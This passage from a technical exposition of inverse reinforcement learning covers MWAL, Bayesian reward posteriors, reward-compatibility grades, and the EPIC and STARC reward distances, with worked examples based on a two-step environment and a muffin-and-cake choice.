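In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, turned this comparison into a game. The learner chooses a policy, and an imaginary opponent chooses the reward that makes the learner's lead over the expert as small as possible. The opponent must choose a weighted average of known state features, with no negative weights. The value of the game is

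v* = max over policies, min over rewards, of (learner's return − expert's return).

The opponent's best choice is to put all the weight on the feature where the learner's lead over the expert is smallest. So v* is positive only if some policy collects more of every feature than the expert does.

By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v* stays the same if the opponent chooses first. The learner can then pick the best policy for the chosen reward, and its lead over the expert is the expert's shortfall under that reward. So v* is the expert's smallest shortfall across all rewards in the class. It is never negative, and it is zero if the expert is optimal under at least one of these rewards.

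Suppose the expert in the original two-step environment goes left 62 per cent of the time. The lead that the learner can guarantee depends on the features:

| Features that the learner assumes are never bad | Guaranteed lead |
|---|---|
| being in G, avoiding L | 0.38 |
| being in G, being in L | 0 |
| being in G, not being in G | 0 |

In the first row, always going left is better on both features. The class in the second row includes a reward that gives the same returns as A, apart from scale. Always going left would beat the expert under that reward, but the learner cannot guarantee a lead because L might be worth more than G. In the last row, the learner doesn't know whether G is good or bad. Syed and Schapire point out that including every feature along with its negative forces v* to zero, and the learner then mimics the expert.

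Their algorithm, MWAL, finds an approximate solution as follows.

1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Find the best policy for the reward that these weights define.
3. Compare the policy's feature totals with the expert's, and move weight towards the features where its lead is smallest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then use a mixture of all the policies found, picking one at random before each episode.

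With 10 features, a discount factor of 0.9 and returns between −10 and 10, about 10,800 demonstrations and 9,300 rounds of exact planning are enough to guarantee, with 95 per cent probability, that the learner's lead is within 1 of v*. The guarantee weakens if the true reward is outside the class. For example, if the closest reward in the class is wrong by up to 0.05 per state, the learner could lose another 1.

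Syed and Schapire tested MWAL in a driving simulator with features that treat speed as good and collisions and leaving the road as bad.

| Demonstrations | Expert's speed | Expert's collisions per second | Learner's speed | Learner's collisions per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | fast | 1.1 | fast | 0.5 |
| Bad expert | slow | 2.23 | medium | 0 |
| None | – | – | medium | 0 |

The learner did better than both experts, but it had more collisions after watching the fast expert than with no demonstrations. If speed were all that mattered, slowing down would put the learner behind the fast expert, so it kept its speed up and accepted some collisions. Its performance is guaranteed only relative to the expert's, and a reckless expert can make the learner more reckless.

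MWAL also needs the dynamics. When these are unknown, Syed and Schapire propose estimating them from the demonstrations and treating every state-action pair that the expert seldom visits as leading to a dead end. This rules out most improvements that depend on actions the expert avoids. Unlabelled trajectories could show where those actions lead, which would give the learner more ways to beat the expert.

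### Averaging over the possible rewards

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives each candidate reward a probability before any data arrive. It multiplies this by the probability of the demonstrations under that reward and rescales the results to get a posterior. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), each recorded action a in state s contributes the factor

exp(c · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(c · Q(s, b)),

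where Q is the optimal action value under the candidate reward. This is the Boltzmann-rational model with a temperature of 1/c, so a higher c means a more reliable expert.

Suppose the learner sees 100 demonstrations in the original environment, and the expert goes left in 62 of them. With c = 1, these data are about 160,000 times as probable under A as under C, the reward that gives 0.5 at G and 1 at L. They are exactly as probable under B as under A. A million more demonstrations would practically eliminate C but would not change the prior odds between A and B. If the learner assigns probability p to A and 1 − p to B, going right after the rerouting returns 0.5 + p on average, and going left returns 1. The learner should therefore go right if p is above one half, and whether it is depends only on the prior.

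Even a uniform prior over rewards can favour some expert policies over others, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prove in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. For example, suppose G had three exits and L had one, and every reward were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. An optimal expert could take the best of G's exits, so it would go left with probability 0.675, although half of the possible deterministic policies go right.

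Lazzati and Metelli propose a prior that is uniform over rewards whose optimal values and losses from mistakes stay within fixed limits. Under this prior, every deterministic policy is equally likely to be the optimal expert's in the original environment, though not necessarily in a new one. They also show that a learner can minimise its average shortfall by planning with the average reward, since a policy's return is linear in the reward.

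For a soft-optimal expert who visits every state, every reward that fits is λ log π(a | s), where π is the expert's policy, plus shaping terms from the value function V. The prior treats positive and negative values of V alike, so the shaping terms cancel in the average and leave λ log π(a | s). This is the myopic reward, which a learner could find by counting the expert's actions. After the rerouting, a learner that used it would keep going left and lose 0.5 under A.

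In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effects of the four movement actions, so that "left" moved the agent right. The learner mostly tried to repeat the expert's actions, whereas an expert trying to reach a particular square would have changed its actions. Lazzati and Metelli compared the policies but not their returns under a true reward, so the results cannot show which response would have been better.

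A learner can also use the posterior to be cautious. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) balances the average return against the conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst part of the posterior. Suppose A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4, and the learner measures risk over the worst 40 per cent of the posterior. Going right returns 1.1 on average but 0.5 in the worst part, while going left always returns 1, so the learner should go right only if it puts more than five-sixths of the weight on the average return.

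*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which caution changes the learner's route. The learner knows the reward of every tile on a grid except one, which lies on the shortest way to the goal. Based on the average reward, crossing this tile is worth 8.0 and going around it is worth 5.2. When the learner subtracts two standard deviations from the average, crossing is worth only 2.7, so the learner goes around.

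Computing the posterior can take a long time because its formula requires the optimal action values for each candidate reward. A program that samples 100,000 rewards may have to solve 100,000 planning problems. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead estimates a distribution over action values and derives the rewards from it. The Alignment Auditor limits the computation by considering only linear rewards. Faster computation does not make the posterior less dependent on the prior where the data provide no information about the reward.

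### Grading rewards by the expert's shortfall

A learner may not need a probability for each reward if it can tell how badly the reward fits. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, grade a reward r by the expert's shortfall under it:

C(r) = (best possible return under r) − (expert's return under r).

The feasible reward set contains the rewards with a grade of zero. Rewards outside it range from nearly right to completely wrong. In the paper's example, an expert chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. A reward that gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0 has a grade of 0.01. Lowering the muffin's value to 0 raises the grade to 1.

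This small change makes the problem manageable in large state spaces. Lazzati and colleagues consider S one-step tasks, each with two actions. The first action always earns the same unknown amount θ, and the second earns nothing. If the expert takes the first action in every state, any θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If it takes the second action in even one state, only θ = 0 is feasible. A learner must therefore check the expert's action in all S states to find the feasible set. But with a million equally likely states, a single exception changes the grade of θ = 1 only slightly, from 0 to 0.000001.

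*Reward Compatibility* describes an algorithm, CATY-IRL, that estimates the two parts of the grade separately. The learner explores the environment without a reward until it can predict the best possible return for any reward it might receive later. This phase does not use the demonstrations, as *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) notes; they serve only to estimate the expert's return. When the learner receives a reward, it accepts it if the estimated grade is below a chosen threshold. If the estimates are within ε of the truth, the learner can lower the threshold by ε to avoid accepting bad rewards, or raise it by ε to avoid rejecting good ones.

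For a ten-step task with rewards between 0 and 1, about 880 demonstrations are enough to estimate the expert's return under one reward to within 0.5, with 97.5 per cent probability. About 2,260 are enough for a thousand candidate rewards. If the dynamics and reward are linear in known features, the numbers of demonstrations and exploration episodes in the guarantee don't depend on the number of states.

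A learner with a fixed set of unlabelled trajectories cannot explore, so it may not know the best possible return. In this case, *Reward Compatibility* gives a range of grades that covers every version of the dynamics consistent with the data. The table shows these ranges for an expert who always goes left in the original two-step environment.

| Reward | Grade with demonstrations only | Grade after "start, right, L" |
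|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 for "right" only | 1 | 1 |

A learner that has only demonstrations and tolerates grades of up to 0.5 could accept A, even though it could not certify A as feasible. It would also have to accept C, because A and C have the same range, but one unlabelled trajectory would let it tell them apart.

The offline version, CATY-OFF-IRL, estimates the expert's return directly from the demonstrations, so unlike PIRLO, it doesn't need the unlabelled data to include the expert's actions. However, its guarantee holds only for a small, finite set of states, because it depends on how often the behaviour policy visits the rarest state-action pair in the data. The extension to large state spaces so far applies only to learners that can explore.

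### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Grades compare a reward with an expert, but they do not show whether two accepted rewards would lead to different decisions. For example, moving the 1 in the first muffin reward from the cake to the soup leaves its grade at 0.01 but changes the best choice.

Shaping can change every number in a reward without changing behaviour, so distances such as EPIC, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), and *STARC* (2023) remove such differences before comparing rewards. A STARC distance replaces all rewards that differ only by potential shaping or S′-redistribution with a single representative. It then scales the representatives to the same size and takes half the distance between them, which gives a number from 0 to 1.

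In the original two-step environment, the first step of the distance calculation leaves only the return from left minus the return from right. This difference is 0.5 for A and B, and −0.5 for C. Scaling turns these values into 1, 1 and −1, so A is at distance 0 from B and distance 1 from C. After the rerouting, the difference is −0.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so the distance between A and B becomes 1. A learner that knows the new dynamics can therefore tell that its choice between A and B now matters.

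EPIC does not depend on the dynamics. It gives a distance of zero between A and a version of B that rewards arriving at G instead of going left, because the two are equivalent in every environment. It can distinguish A from the original B even before the rerouting, if the comparison includes transitions that never happen in that environment, such as "start, left, L".

EPIC and STARC distances both come with guarantees about regret, the true return a learner loses by optimising the wrong reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proves that as the EPIC distance goes to zero, so does the regret of a policy that is optimal for the wrong reward. *STARC* argues that, under its own definition of worst-case regret, EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound, while STARC distances give both. The lower bound means that when the STARC distance is large, the worst-case regret is also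 large.

Only a small distance from the true reward is reassuring. Skalse and Abate note that almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so a reward at that distance from the true one is little better than a random guess. The learner can't measure this distance because it doesn't know the true reward, but it can measure the distances between the candidate rewards that fit its data. If these are all small in the new environment, and the true reward is among the candidates, the learner can use any of them.

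### Optimising a reward or staying close to the expert

When the environment has not changed, a reward's good grade is a reason to copy the expert instead of optimising that reward. If a reward with a grade of 0.01 is the true one, a learner that optimises it gains at most 0.01 over copying the expert, but it can lose far more if the true reward is different. Suppose the muffin eater is allergic to cake, and the true rewards are 1 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 0 for the soup. A learner that optimises the reward with the grade of 0.01 chooses the cake and loses 2 compared with copying the expert, which is the largest loss possible with rewards between −1 and 1.

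Optimising the inferred reward makes more sense if the expert makes mistakes. The learner can do this gradually by maximising that reward minus β times its divergence from the expert's policy, with a smaller β letting it depart further from the expert. The low-toxicity models in the Alignment Auditor experiments had the same kind of penalty for diverging from their baseline. Suppose the expert now chooses the muffin 98 per cent of the time and the other two 1 per cent each, for a true average return of 0.97.

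| β | Muffin | Cake | Soup | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 98.9% | 1.1% | 0% | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 0% | −0.99 |

With β = 0.1, the learner stops choosing the soup, which the inferred reward correctly rates far below the muffin. With β = 0.001, it also acts on the difference of 0.01 between the muffin and the cake, which is wrong. The learner would need the true reward to find the best β.

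Staying close to the expert's actions offers no such protection when the environment changes. If the two moves in the two-step environment swapped destinations, a learner that kept going left would end up in L and get a return of 0 under reward A, while going right would give 1.5. Under reward B, going left would still be better, with a return of 1 instead of 0.5. Copying the expert's actions in a new environment therefore also relies on an assumption about which reward is correct.
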